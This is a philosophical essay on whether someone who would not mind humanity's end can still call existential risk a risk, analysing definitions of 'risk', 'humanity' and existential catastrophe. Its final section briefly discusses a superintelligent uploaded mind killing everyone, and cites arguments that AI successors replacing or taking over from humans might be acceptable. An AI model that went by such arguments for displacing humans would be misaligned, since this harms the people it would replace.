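# Can existential risk concern someone who thinks humanity is not worth preserving?

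## What is existential risk, and who might deny that it is a risk?

An existential risk is a risk of an event that would end humanity early or permanently destroy most of what its future could have been. The standard examples include nuclear war, engineered diseases and the impact of a large asteroid. Most people who write about the subject assume such an event would be among the worst things that could happen. Some people think the end of humanity would be no great loss, or even an improvement. Others accept that it would be terrible but think nobody can do anything about it. It is unclear whether either group should call it a "risk".

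People already speak of existential threats to things they want to disappear. VOA (2022), the US-funded broadcaster, quoted David Maxwell of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who said that North Koreans "armed with information are an existential threat to the regime". The recommendation that followed was to send North Korea as much information as possible, that is, to increase the threat. Brookings' *The new Iranian revolution has begun* likewise describes the Islamic Republic as moving closer to collapse and urges the United States to support the people in the streets.

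Maxwell is easy to understand because the threat is to the regime, not the speaker, who can name it and hope it succeeds. But "there is a risk that the regime will fall" sounds like something a diplomat who wants it to hold would say. An exile who wants it gone would more naturally speak of a chance. So "a risk that X will end" seems to imply that the speaker cares for X, while "an existential threat to X" seems to leave this open. The phrase "existential risk to humanity" combines elements of both.

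The comparison with a dictatorship is also imperfect because the exile is outside the regime and loses nothing when it falls. Someone who would not mind the end of humanity is still human, and if the end came soon, it would kill them and everyone they know.

### The definitions

The idea that humanity could end permanently through natural causes is fairly recent. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a short history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) point out that in old stories of the end of the world, humanity survives somewhere, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or in a new cosmic cycle. Scientists largely rejected the idea that any species could go extinct until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that certain bones from Siberia and North America had belonged to mammoths and mastodons. A research field devoted to existential risk took shape only in the early 2000s, and Beard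 and Torres note that its members disagree about the definitions of key terms, among other things.

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) contains the first published definition, which builds on a grid that sorts risks by how many people they would affect and how severely. A stolen car is a personal risk that the owner can endure, while a fatal crash is what Bostrom calls "terminal" for the driver. Genocide is terminal for a whole people. A lifetime in prison also counts as terminal, because it destroys any prospect of the life the prisoner wanted. Existential risks are those that are terminal for humankind as a whole, where "an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The term was still new when Bostrom wrote of "what I call 'existential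 risks'" in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice that went out with an early draft of the paper.

Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) counted a risk as existential if it could cause the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or could drastically and permanently destroy that life's "potential for desirable future development". The revision added the words "premature" and "desirable", which matter here.

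*The Precipice* (Ord 2020), which brought the subject to a wide readership, uses a shorter definition. It defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential catastrophe as that destruction. The definition omits both of the words Bostrom added, so "potential" has to convey what they conveyed.

Writers often use three terms in these definitions interchangeably. Extinction is the end of humanity. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or permanently ruins its future, with or without survivors. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) defines an existential risk as a risk of an existential catastrophe, so the risk can exist for centuries without the catastrophe occurring. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives an example of how confusing these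 terms does harm. A paper on engineered pandemics gave each outbreak a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, that cannot be right, since any global pandemic carries at least a small risk of ending humanity. The intended meaning was presumably "causing an existential catastrophe".

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a case in which extinction and existential catastrophe are separate events. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, with surveillance so complete that nobody can ever rebel. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop all farming for decades and the last humans starve. The volcano causes the extinction, but most of the damage happened when the regime took power, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to call that takeover the existential catastrophe. Ord accordingly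 lists three forms of existential catastrophe: a world without humans, a world where civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, and a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form with no way out.

The standard definitions of existential risk include both human extinction and humans living under permanent tyranny. A person who is calm about the first may still be horrified by the second.

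### Why "premature"

Some extinctions are not existential catastrophes. Humanity has to end some day, if only because the universe will eventually reach heat death, a state with no usable energy left. Greaves uses this to reject the simplest definition, which equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. If humanity lasted as long as the laws of thermodynamics allow, there would be nothing to prevent, and calling its end a catastrophe would not help anyone make a decision. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom goes further and calls such an end an existential success, provided that humanity had by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential. Ord, quoted by Convergence Analysis, makes the same exception for an extinction that comes after humanity or its descendants have fulfilled their potential.

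Bostrom counts extinction as premature if it comes before "technological maturity", a stage at which humanity's productive power and control over nature are close to the most that anyone could feasibly achieve. By that definition, the extinction of a contented farming people after fifty million years would still be premature. A looser reading, which stays closest to Greaves's argument, is that extinction is premature when humanity, including any successors that count as humanity, ends well before it would otherwise have to.

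The word "premature" also suggests regret, because people usually regret a premature death. Someone who would welcome the end of humanity can agree that it would be premature, in the sense of coming much earlier than physics required, without regretting it. Part of the dispute is whether the definitions allow the word to be used without implying regret.

### Two people who might object

The first person to consider is someone who accepts extinction, judging that it would be good, neutral or at least not very bad for humans to die out, in some or all of the ways this could happen. Few people are indifferent to how it happens. Someone might accept a gentle end, in which people stop having children, and still abhor a nuclear war. Greaves treats it as an open controversy whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all, and mentions several reasons to doubt it. One might think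 that preventing suffering matters far more than adding happiness, or that humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better off without us. One might also hold that nobody loses anything by never having been born, in which case the billions of future people who would not exist are not victims.

The other is the fatalist, who thinks that nothing anyone does can change whether the catastrophe happens. Ord takes the opposite view, that "our choices can still make all the difference", and most of the field shares it. Fatalism is different from pessimism, though the two are easily confused. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent but believes that hard work could bring it down to 89 is a pessimist with a reason to act, while a fatalist might put the chance at only 10 per cent and think that no amount of work would change it. A person can also be a fatalist about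 one danger and not the rest. Bostrom mentions the possibility that a change in the structure of empty space, which began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, is already on its way here and will destroy everything it reaches. Hardly anyone thinks that any policy could prevent this.

The fatalist may love humanity and dread its end. The person who accepts extinction may be sure that governments could prevent it tomorrow. They are rejecting different parts of the usual case for worrying, and an answer that satisfies one of them need not touch the other. (Somebody could of course hold both views, and would probably sleep well.)

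### Values and expected value

Stating these disagreements exactly takes two pieces of vocabulary.

A concept is value-laden if using it involves judging that something is good, bad, wanted or unwanted. "Weed" is value-laden because a weed is a plant that someone does not want where it is growing. Two gardeners can agree about a plant's species, height and root system and still disagree about whether it is a weed. "Desirable", in Bostrom's 2013 definition, is clearly value-laden, but "extinct" is not, since biologists with different feelings about the dodo all agree that it is extinct. "Risk", "potential" and "catastrophe" are harder to classify, and the answer for the person who accepts extinction depends largely on whether they are value-laden.

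Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose that someone gives humanity's future a score of 100 if it runs its full course and 0 if it ends this century, and puts the chance of the early end at 10 per cent. Then the expected value of the future is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

If a precaution would cut the chance to 5 per cent, the expected value rises to 95. The precaution adds 5 points, so it makes sense to take it if its drawbacks amount to less than that.

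The same calculation gives different results for the people described above. Someone who is neutral about extinction scores both outcomes at 100, so the expected value is 100 with or without the precaution. Someone who thinks extinction would be good might swap the original scores, giving 0 to survival and 100 to the early end. The precaution would then lower the expected value from 10 to 5, making it a mistake even if it were free. The fatalist agrees with the neutral person that the precaution gains nothing, but keeps the original scores and believes the chance of extinction is 10 per cent whatever anyone does, so the expected value stays at 90.

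The calculation matters for the definitions because Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They explain "value" as "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". This works as long as "we" agree on what we care about, but the people in the example disagree.

### Four questions that run together

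Suppose someone says, "I don't think humanity is worth saving, so existential risk isn't real." They could be answering any of four questions, and the remark is a much better answer to some than to others.

Whether an existential catastrophe could happen is a question for astronomers, epidemiologists and scholars of war. People's opinions of humanity don't affect, for example, whether an asteroid is on course to hit Earth.

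Whether to call the prospect a risk is partly a question about the word, and is separate from whether the outcome is possible, as one of Bostrom's examples shows. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time because nobody could yet rule the disaster out. It is less clear what the word requires besides uncertainty, and in particular whether the outcome has to be bad. Bostrom's two papers differ on whether a harmless extinction would count as an existential catastrophe.

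"Concern" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Something concerns a person if it affects them, while being concerned about something is a state of mind. A new tax concerns everyone who will have to pay it, including those who have never heard of it. In the same sense, the end of humanity would concern every living person, whatever they thought of it.

Whether that person has reason to act depends on what they value, whether their actions would make a difference, and what they would have to give up.

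In the case of the dictatorship, the answers can easily differ. An exile from North Korea can believe that the regime might fall, and can agree with Maxwell that a well-informed public is an existential threat to it. The same exile might lie awake thinking about the collapse, from hope or from fear that it will lead to civil war. The exile may also have excellent reasons to act, but they could all be reasons to strengthen the threat.

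If the remark that humanity is not worth saving is meant to show that an existential catastrophe can't happen, it is a weak argument, because it bases a forecast on a preference. Read charitably, it is about the word "risk". People use that word for the chance of something bad, and the speaker does not think an existential catastrophe would be bad.

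## Does calling something a risk say that it would be bad?

The remark that existential risk isn't real because humanity isn't worth saving depends on a claim about English, namely that a risk is a chance of something bad. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes everyday usage in much the same way: the word refers, rather vaguely, to situations in which something undesirable may or may not happen. Specialists have added narrower senses. Hansson distinguishes five common ones and illustrates them all with smoking:

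- An unwanted event that may or may not happen. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers face.
- The cause of such an event. Smoking is itself a health risk, and in industrialised countries the most important one.
- The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50 per cent.
- The expected value of such events, which is their probability multiplied by a measure of how bad they would be. In this sense the total risk from smoking is higher than that from any other cause that risk analysts have studied.
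- The fact that someone is deciding with known probabilities. Doctors know the odds of the various smoking diseases so well that choosing whether to smoke can count as a "decision under risk".

Four of the five mention an unwanted event. The exception is the last, which comes from decision theory. If a friend offers to toss a coin and pay for a holiday in either Rome or Lisbon, accepting is a decision under risk, even for someone who would be delighted with both. But this sense is little use for existential risk, because nobody knows the probability of human extinction the way they know a coin's. "Nuclear war is an existential risk" uses the word for a cause, and "the existential risk this century is 5 per cent" uses it for a probability. (None of the five senses requires that anyone could prevent the event.)

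The expected-value sense of "risk" depends on a judgment about what is bad, although it looks the most scientific. The formula that Hansson describes multiplies an outcome's probability by its "disvalue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this sense entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Analysts often measure disvalue by the number of deaths, so a one in 1,000 chance that a roller coaster kills one person and a one in a million chance that a reactor accident kills 1,000 both come to 0.001 deaths. Anyone can count deaths, whatever their values, but deaths can only stand in for disvalue if they are bad. Someone who was neutral about extinction, including the deaths involved, would therefore have to put the risk at zero, however likely extinction was.

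### Unwanted by whom?

The definitions don't specify who has to find the event unwanted. It could be the speaker, the party at risk, or people in general.

Someone can call an outcome a risk without thinking it would be bad. A police officer can write in a report that the burglars chose a moonless night to reduce the risk of being seen, even though the officer would have been very pleased if someone had seen them. In other cases the choice of word does reflect the speaker's own view, as when an exile who wants the regime to fall talks of a chance, not a risk, that it will.

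The burglars' own wishes seem to matter more here, and linguistic work supports this. In *Frame Integration, Head Switching, and Translation*, Hasegawa, Ohara and colleagues (2016) studied English sentences with the verb "risk", most of them from a large collection of British texts, and how to translate them into Japanese. They point out that "he risked his health" doesn't tell us what the man did. He may have gone into the jungle or taken up boxing. The verb evokes a situation with a protagonist, an asset the protagonist values, and a harm the protagonist would not welcome. They cite a news report that about a hundred gay couples would "risk arrest" by kissing in Piccadilly Circus. The reporter could have written the same sentence whether he or she thought the arrests justified or outrageous. If the couples had been hoping for arrest, as protesters sometimes are, "court arrest" would have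 been better.

According to Hasegawa and colleagues, someone who says that a man risked his health considers what the man did potentially harmful to him. The speaker is judging how things would go for the man, which is different from minding if he is harmed.

Donato and Barton reach a similar position in *An Ontological Analysis of Risk in Basic Formal Ontology*, starting from the more practical question of how databases should classify risks. In their example, a man called Paul walks under an unstable ceiling. The instability is a physical property of the ceiling and would be there even if Paul had stayed at home. It becomes a risk because Paul is underneath and doesn't want to be hurt, whether or not he knows about the instability or is even awake. If Paul has an enemy, Vladimir, who wants him crushed, the same instability is an opportunity for Vladimir. So a risk is always a risk for somebody,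 and two people can agree about the ceiling's physical condition even though only one of them faces a risk.

Donato and Barton also hold that if Paul stopped caring whether he was hurt, the risk to him would disappear. This fits ordinary usage badly, since hospitals describe some patients as "at risk" precisely because those patients want to harm themselves. They could reply that their condition only requires some agent or group to be averse to the harm, and the hospital staff are. But then the relevant wishes are no longer those of the person in danger. A simpler repair is to replace "unwanted by" with "bad for", which also covers a baby asleep beside an open fire, who is at risk despite having no opinion about fires.

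Someone who accepts extinction and would not mind dying in it faces no risk if risk depends on what they want, but may face as much as anyone else if it depends on what would harm them.

In public risk analysis, "unwanted" most likely means "unwanted by people in general", since tables of hazards don't name anybody in particular. This reading works well when nearly everyone shares the values involved. Doctors who compare two painkillers don't argue about whether less pain is better. Human extinction seems similar, although a few people disagree that it would be bad. But if "unwanted" means "unwanted by most people", even someone who would welcome extinction can call it a risk, just as a gardener who likes dandelions can admit that they are weeds.

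### Facts, values and thick concepts

Hansson (2010) concludes in *Risk* that risk involves both facts and values. He disagrees both with researchers who treat risk as a physical quantity that exists whatever anyone thinks of it and with those who treat it as a social construction that doesn't depend on physical facts.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the factual half. Someone who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous may be uncertain whether one could poison them, but there is no risk of this because grass snakes have no poison. The coin toss for a holiday illustrates the evaluative half. The outcome is uncertain, but outside decision theory people would not normally say that the winner faces a risk of going to Lisbon.

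Philosophers call a concept like this "thick" because it both describes and evaluates. The usual example is "cruel". Calling a teacher cruel describes the teacher's behavior and condemns it. "Good" and "wrong" are "thin" because they evaluate without describing much. Philosophers disagree about whether one can separate the two parts of a thick concept.

On the older view, a word's description can be separated from its evaluation. The description determines what the word applies to, and the evaluation is an attitude that speakers add. Body mass index works roughly like this. Anyone with a scale and a tape measure can work out whether a person's index is above 25, and any disapproval comes afterwards. If "risk" were similar, someone who accepts extinction could call it a risk without disapproving of it.

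Critics of this view, among them John McDowell and Bernard Williams, doubt that the description can be separated from the evaluation. Defining cruelty as "causing pain on purpose" would include dentists and leave out a teacher who humiliates a child by pretending not to hear her. We could add exceptions, but we would choose them by asking which cases deserve condemnation. Someone who had no idea why anyone objects to cruelty could not continue the list correctly.

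*Thick Concepts in Practice* (Möller 2009) applies this argument to risk. The thesis identifies three aspects of risk that involve value judgements and argues that no combination of natural quantities, such as probability and harm, can replace them.

One factor is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Villagers might say that a rope bridge fails once in 10,000 crossings, while engineers who have examined another bridge put its failure rate at one in 5,000. Many people would rather cross the second bridge, even though its stated probability of failure is twice as high. There is no agreed formula for how much the better evidence should count.

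How risky something is can also depend on how the danger is spread over different people. Steel cables along a road save lives overall by stopping cars from leaving it, but they are especially dangerous to motorcyclists. Whether they make the road less risky depends partly on whether fewer deaths overall can make up for the greater danger to motorcyclists. Sweden has expanded the use of such cables, while Norway has banned them.

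The last question is which harms to count. If some fatal car crashes are suicides, counting them makes driving look more dangerous than it is for someone deciding whether to drive to work. A suicide and an accident may leave exactly the same bodies and wreckage, so the reason for leaving the suicides out is not physical.

CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, which describes an EU-funded project on the same theme, concludes that risk has objective aspects even though it also has evaluative ones. Whether a bridge will hold, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's values. The project also concluded that, in practice, risk analysis needs more deliberation.

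Möller argues convincingly that people need values to decide how large a risk is and which harms to count, but this does not show that everyone who uses the word "risk" must hold those values. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community considers unclean and predict its verdict on a food that nobody there has seen before. The anthropologist has to understand why the community cares, but does not have to follow its rules. Someone who thinks extinction would be fine could learn to use "existential risk" in the same way.

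### Risk without the badness

Some risk analysts leave badness out altogether. Aven (2010) collects definitions from the technical literature, several of which are neutral. One equates risk with the combination of an event's probability and its consequences. Another is a set of triplets,

(sᵢ, pᵢ, cᵢ), for i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and cᵢ its consequence. For a large asteroid, the entry might consist of an impact this century, a very small number, and the death of every human being. A person who dreads extinction and a person who longs for it could fill in the same line. *Risk analysis and management* goes further, and *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* includes "Risk relates to negative consequences" in a list of myths about risk. Investors also sometimes speak of "upside risk", the possibility that a price will do better than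 expected.

Defining risk as only a probability and a specified outcome is appealing here because someone who would accept human extinction then has no reason to deny that existential risk exists. They can turn to whether to do anything about it. Analysts can also estimate probabilities before anyone has settled what to value.

However, the triplet fits a lottery win as well as an asteroid. Specialists may define "risk" as a technical term however they please, but residents who ask which of two power stations carries the greater risk are using the ordinary word, and an answer in another sense doesn't answer their question. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, examined how people use the words in everyday language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this work as evidence that the technical definitions have had virtually no effect on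 non-technical usage. Some of the other technical definitions on Aven's list aren't neutral either, since they mention "adverse effects", "expected loss" or something "of human value" at stake.

One philosophical account, the modal account, defines risk by closeness instead of probability. On this account, an event is risky if it happens in possible worlds close to our own, meaning roughly that little would have to change for it to happen. A near miss between two aircraft would count as very risky even if such incidents were extremely rare. The account concerns how likely or how near the event must be, and one can combine it with any view about whether the event must be bad.

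### Where does the badness come in?

If the ordinary word does involve badness, it could do so in several ways. Badness might be part of what the speaker asserts, just as someone who calls a man a bachelor asserts that he is unmarried. It might be a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted. Whether a speaker says "Anna has stopped smoking" or "Anna hasn't stopped smoking", they take for granted that Anna used to smoke. Or it might be a mere suggestion, which the speaker can withdraw. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but the speaker can add "in fact, they all have" without contradiction.

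We can test whether a risk claim asserts badness by looking at its denial. Suppose a skier is thrilled by a forecast of heavy snow. If "there is a risk of snow" asserted both that snow may come and that snow would be bad, the skier could truthfully say "there is no risk of snow tomorrow", since the second part is false. But anyone who heard this would think that snow wasn't expected. The denial concerns only whether it will snow, and the badness stays in the background, as Anna's smoking does.

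However, it would be too strong to say that calling something a risk presupposes that the speaker thinks it would be bad. "There is a risk of snow, and I hope we get a metre of it" is slightly odd, but people would understand it, perhaps as a joke at drivers' expense. "Anna has stopped smoking, and she never smoked" fails because the second half denies what "stopped" presupposes.

"The regime is at risk, and a good thing too" sounds natural, but it would be a contradiction if calling something a risk meant that the speaker thought the outcome bad. The badness could instead be badness for the regime, which can be good for the country, or it could be a suggestion that the speaker has withdrawn. We can test these two explanations by trying to withdraw the badness for the regime as well. "The regime is at risk, though losing power would do it nothing but good" sounds much stranger. The speaker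 seems to need some point of view from which the fall would be a loss, but doesn't have to share it.

"Smallpox was at risk of extinction" is a harder case. By the mid-1970s a worldwide vaccination campaign had nearly wiped out the disease, and the last natural infection was in 1977. On the neutral view, the sentence is true and unremarkable. But to most people it sounds like a joke, as though extinction would be bad for the virus. "The disease was close to extinction" describes the same facts without sounding odd.

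The sentence about smallpox may sound odd because listeners can't easily find a point of view from which its extinction would be a loss. A regime consists of people with something to lose. Coral reefs and old bridges have no wants, but they can be at risk because many people value them. Smallpox has no wants either, and hardly anyone valued it. The speaker's gladness that smallpox has gone doesn't explain the oddness, since the speaker is also glad about the regime and that sentence sounded fine. The smallpox sentence would sound natural from a virologist who hoped to keep the last samples for research, or from a biologist who thinks that organisms do well or badly in their own right, whether or not they have minds.

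These examples best fit the view that "risk" presupposes that the outcome would be bad from some point of view listeners can identify. Listeners assume that point of view is the speaker's unless something indicates otherwise.

The choice between the accounts affects how someone who accepts extinction should respond when a friend mentions the existential risk from engineered diseases. If badness were part of the assertion, they could say "that's false", even if they thought such a disease quite likely. If the friend is presupposing that everyone thinks extinction would be bad, neither "yes" nor "no" is right, and they should question the assumption, as a lifelong non-smoker would if asked whether they had stopped smoking. If the badness is only a suggestion, or a presupposition about how most people see extinction, they can say "yes, though I wouldn't mind". On the neutral account, "yes" is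 enough.

Someone who thinks humanity is not worth preserving can sensibly say "existential risk isn't real" only if calling something a risk asserts that it would be bad, and the skier's case counts strongly against that. The statement is also likely to mislead, because most listeners will take it as a prediction about what will happen.

### "A risk to" and "a risk that"

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing "a risk to X", which names the party at risk, with "a risk that p", which describes something that might happen without naming anyone who would suffer from it.

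Dictionaries that linguists build for computers make a similar distinction between the thing at risk and the harm that might come to it. PreMOn's *Being_at_risk*, an entry from the FrameNet database of English word meanings, describes an asset that a harmful event is liable to affect. PreMOn's *Risky_situation* has the example "The primary risk is to our infrastructure", which names the asset but not the harm, while *Run_risk* has "There was a risk of fire", which names only the harm. The verb "risk" has the same two patterns. Hasegawa and colleagues contrast "risked her life", which names what a woman might lose, with "risked losing his life savings", which names what might happen to a man.

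When a sentence calls something a risk without saying for whom, listeners have to supply someone, usually the speaker or the people the speaker is talking to. An arsonist could tell an accomplice that there is a risk that the fire will go out, while the owner of the building would say there is a chance that it will.

This explains why a regime's enemies can naturally say "the regime is at risk", while "there is a risk that the regime will fall" sounds more natural from its friends. Similarly, a person who thinks that other animals would be better off without us can say that an engineered disease is a risk to humanity, because it threatens to end humanity and that would be bad for the humans it killed. But "there is a risk that humanity will die out" would sound like regret, so they might prefer the word "chance".

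The distinction doesn't help everyone who accepts extinction. Someone may think that human lives contain so much suffering that a painless end would be a mercy. On this view extinction wouldn't be bad even for humanity, so "a risk to humanity" is also an awkward phrase, as "the regime is at risk" would be for someone who thought the regime would benefit from losing power. A person with this view can still call extinction a risk to humanity from other people's point of view, which is how the anthropologist uses "unclean".

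The term "existential risk" also makes the distinction easy to miss, because it contains neither "to" nor "that". "An existential risk to humanity" follows the first pattern. "We should halve existential risk this century" follows the second, because the speaker wants to halve the probability that something will happen. Someone can agree to the first phrase because it names a party other than themselves. When the conversation then moves to the second, it is easy to assume that they would regret the outcome themselves.

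### Writing "purported"

The philosopher Simon Knutsson, whose main concern is severe suffering, writes of "purported" risks and disasters. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, takes risks to involve "something unwanted, undesirable, or the like", and concludes that whether something is a risk is partly a question of value. The paper is about such questions, so Knutsson adds "purported" to avoid prejudging them. The word especially signals doubt that the thing in question is a risk or a disaster at all.

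The word "purported" works rather like the non-smoker's objection. It lets Knutsson discuss what other people call a risk without accepting that it would be bad or seeming to deny that it could happen. But a reader who meets "the purported risk of extinction" without the explanation may well think Knutsson doubts that extinction is likely.

Some people think it would be a disaster if the future contained much less happiness than it could have, for example because humans never settled other planets. Knutsson argues that a lifeless planet is not a disaster now and would not be one if it remained lifeless. Knutsson is then more direct, saying that "there is no risk involved", provided that nothing bad might be added and the planet has no bad effects elsewhere. This flatly denies a risk on grounds of value, as the skier did. The skier's denial was misleading, but Knutsson has just explained the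 grounds, so nobody will take this one for a prediction that life is about to appear.

Knutsson's judgment of extinction depends on why people think it matters. The deaths of billions of people would be billions of personal disasters, Knutsson's term for things like serious illness. If the complaint is that happy future people will never exist, Knutsson gives the same answer as for the lifeless planet. On this view, one could call the deaths in an extinction a disaster but would still call the resulting absence of future generations a "purported" disaster.

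## Who or what is at risk, and is its worth part of the definition?

A risk to humanity is different from a risk to eight billion people. A disease that killed everyone would be bad for the people it killed, but humanity would also end if everybody stopped having children and the last generation lived long, comfortable lives, with nobody dying early. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees grow, because every tree eventually dies. People can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza, by contrast, without making more sphinxes.

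The interests of humanity and of individual people can also conflict. Finneron-Burns points out that people could lower the risk of extinction from climate change by giving up many things they enjoy, which might prolong humanity's existence but make the people alive today worse off.

In the dictionary sense, humanity is all living human beings, so it goes extinct when the last one dies. Few writers on existential risk use the word this way.

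### Beyond the species

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom takes "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because the biological idea of a species may not match what we have reason to value. Evolution or technology might change our descendants so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us. Bostrom argues that this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable.

Ord talks about humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. A highly intelligent machine that could not respond to moral reasons would belong to humanity in Bostrom's sense, but probably not in Ord's.

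Greaves reaches a similar definition by starting from the extinction of the human species and refining it. Greaves thinks humans are special because they have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals, and the intelligence to develop technology and perhaps settle other planets. If other beings with both qualities took our place, an impartial observer might see no great loss. That suggests replacing "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", where "sentient" means roughly able to feel. But "on Earth" is too narrow, since it would make a successful move to other planets a catastrophe. Leaving out the location would be too broad, because the end of all life here would then not count if an unrelated civilisation survived in a distant galaxy. Greaves therefore settles on the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

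It is unclear how intelligent life must be to count as "Earth-originating intelligent life." Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines a volcanic winter that kills every human but spares the chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are surely intelligent, so it seems that such life has survived. Most people who worry about existential risk would not find this reassuring. They presumably have a particular kind of intelligence in mind, and to say which kind, they would have to say what they value about it.

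### What people value in humanity

Finneron-Burns argues that this happens generally, and that what people take humanity to be depends on what they value about humans. The philosopher Johann Frick, for example, imagines people living in separate generations, each starting from scratch without knowing that anyone came before. Frick says that the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. In a case Finneron-Burns calls "Last Man Standing", a disaster leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. The species isn't extinct yet, but Finneron-Burns doubts that anyone worried about existential risk would be satisfied to hear that a few happy people had survived.

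There are two ways to understand these reactions. A restaurant that stops serving food is no longer a restaurant, while one that serves terrible food still is, though nobody has much reason to eat there. Finneron-Burns applies a similar distinction to "Hell on Earth", a case in which every human lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, humanity has ended in this case, even though billions of people are alive. If flourishing only makes humanity valuable, humanity still exists but has lost its value.

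Finneron-Burns chooses the first option and defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity has ended in both "Last Man Standing" and "Hell on Earth".

This has the awkward consequence that if the world government in "Hell on Earth" fell after twenty years and the same people began to flourish again, humanity would have gone extinct and come back, although most of its members had been alive throughout. Finneron-Burns could avoid this by requiring only that people be able to flourish in the future. But then people who lead wretched lives now and might do better later would still be humanity, and it would be more natural to say that humanity was faring very badly than that it had gone extinct.

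### Is "a humanity not worth preserving" a contradiction?

If "humanity" meant "whatever is worth preserving about us", saying that humanity wasn't worth preserving would be a contradiction, like calling something a worthless treasure.

Torres's own proposal comes closest to this, defining the group at risk as our current population or any future population "that we care about". For someone who cares about no future population, the group would include only the people alive now. That person could still call a nuclear war an existential risk, but not a gentle end in which people stopped having children.

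Bostrom and Greaves don't go this far. They chose their definitions because of what they value, but they didn't make that value part of the definitions. French law specifies which cheeses may be sold as Roquefort, presumably because people prize the cheese. Someone who hates blue cheese can apply the rules as well as anyone else, and can say without contradiction that Roquefort isn't worth eating. Similarly, someone can agree that humans are intelligent, sentient and from Earth, and still think the world would be better without them. Deciding whether chimpanzees are intelligent enough to qualify may require value judgments, but humans qualify on any plausible answer.

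Finneron-Burns's definition is more complicated because it involves flourishing, which means living well. Someone who objects to how humans treat other animals can agree that humans have reason and culture and are flourishing, and still wish they were gone. But someone who thinks nearly all human lives contain too much suffering to be good must say that hardly anyone flourishes. By this definition, humanity might then already be extinct, or might never have existed, so nothing would be at risk. This seems to be a problem for the definition, since it is clear whom the pessimist is talking about.

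### A species that loses what people value

In another of Finneron-Burns's cases, "The Stupid Virus", an infection spreads around the world and takes away people's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but without complex language, art or science. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity has ended. The philosopher Derek Parfit described people who think progress in the sciences, the arts and justice matters most, and Finneron-Burns argues that they should not prefer this outcome to extinction. It is debatable whether intelligent life would have ended in the sense Bostrom's definition requires, but this matters little because the definition also counts a permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential catastrophe.

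The people who accept extinction would disagree with each other about the virus, even if they had all said beforehand that humanity wasn't worth preserving. Someone concerned about other animals might be relieved, since humans who couldn't reason couldn't run factory farms. That person might not object to the survivors, because the complaint is about the abilities that Finneron-Burns includes in humanity, not about the species. For someone concerned about human suffering, the virus could make things worse, because the survivors would still feel pain but would no longer have medicine.

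It also seems too strong to say that the virus ends humanity. If a few doctors escaped infection and found a cure, they would probably say that humanity had recovered. It would be strange to say that they had brought it back from extinction. If no cure were possible, the loss would be far greater, but the patients would be the same people.

### Successors that replace the species

Torres describes a case in which *Homo sapiens* disappears but intelligent life continues. Over millions of years, natural selection turns our descendants into a new species that is wiser, healthier and more altruistic than we are. If an existential catastrophe is defined as the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, this outcome counts as one, even though it seems good. Torres calls this the "Problem of Good Extinction".

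The "Problem of Bad Extinction" is the reverse. In it, someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a supercomputer, which reproduces the workings of the extremist's brain. The mind copies itself, and the copies become far more intelligent than any human, violently kill everyone, settle the universe and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and prospered, so on Bostrom's wording no existential catastrophe has happened. Torres points out that Bostrom nevertheless treats this kind of takeover as an existential risk.

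Torres's phrase "that we care about" gives the expected answer in both cases, because most people would welcome the wiser descendants and not the murderous copies. It works less well when people disagree about the successors. Finneron-Burns cites Derek Shiller, who argues that artificial intelligences could live significantly better lives than humans, and that we should therefore "engineer the extinction of the human race" to free up resources for them. On Greaves's definition, Shiller isn't recommending an existential catastrophe if the successors are sentient and their lives are good. Greaves adds that even a takeover by machines that felt nothing need not be an existential catastrophe, if the machines went on to create many other beings with high welfare. On Finneron-Burns's definition, however, Shiller is recommending the end of humanity.

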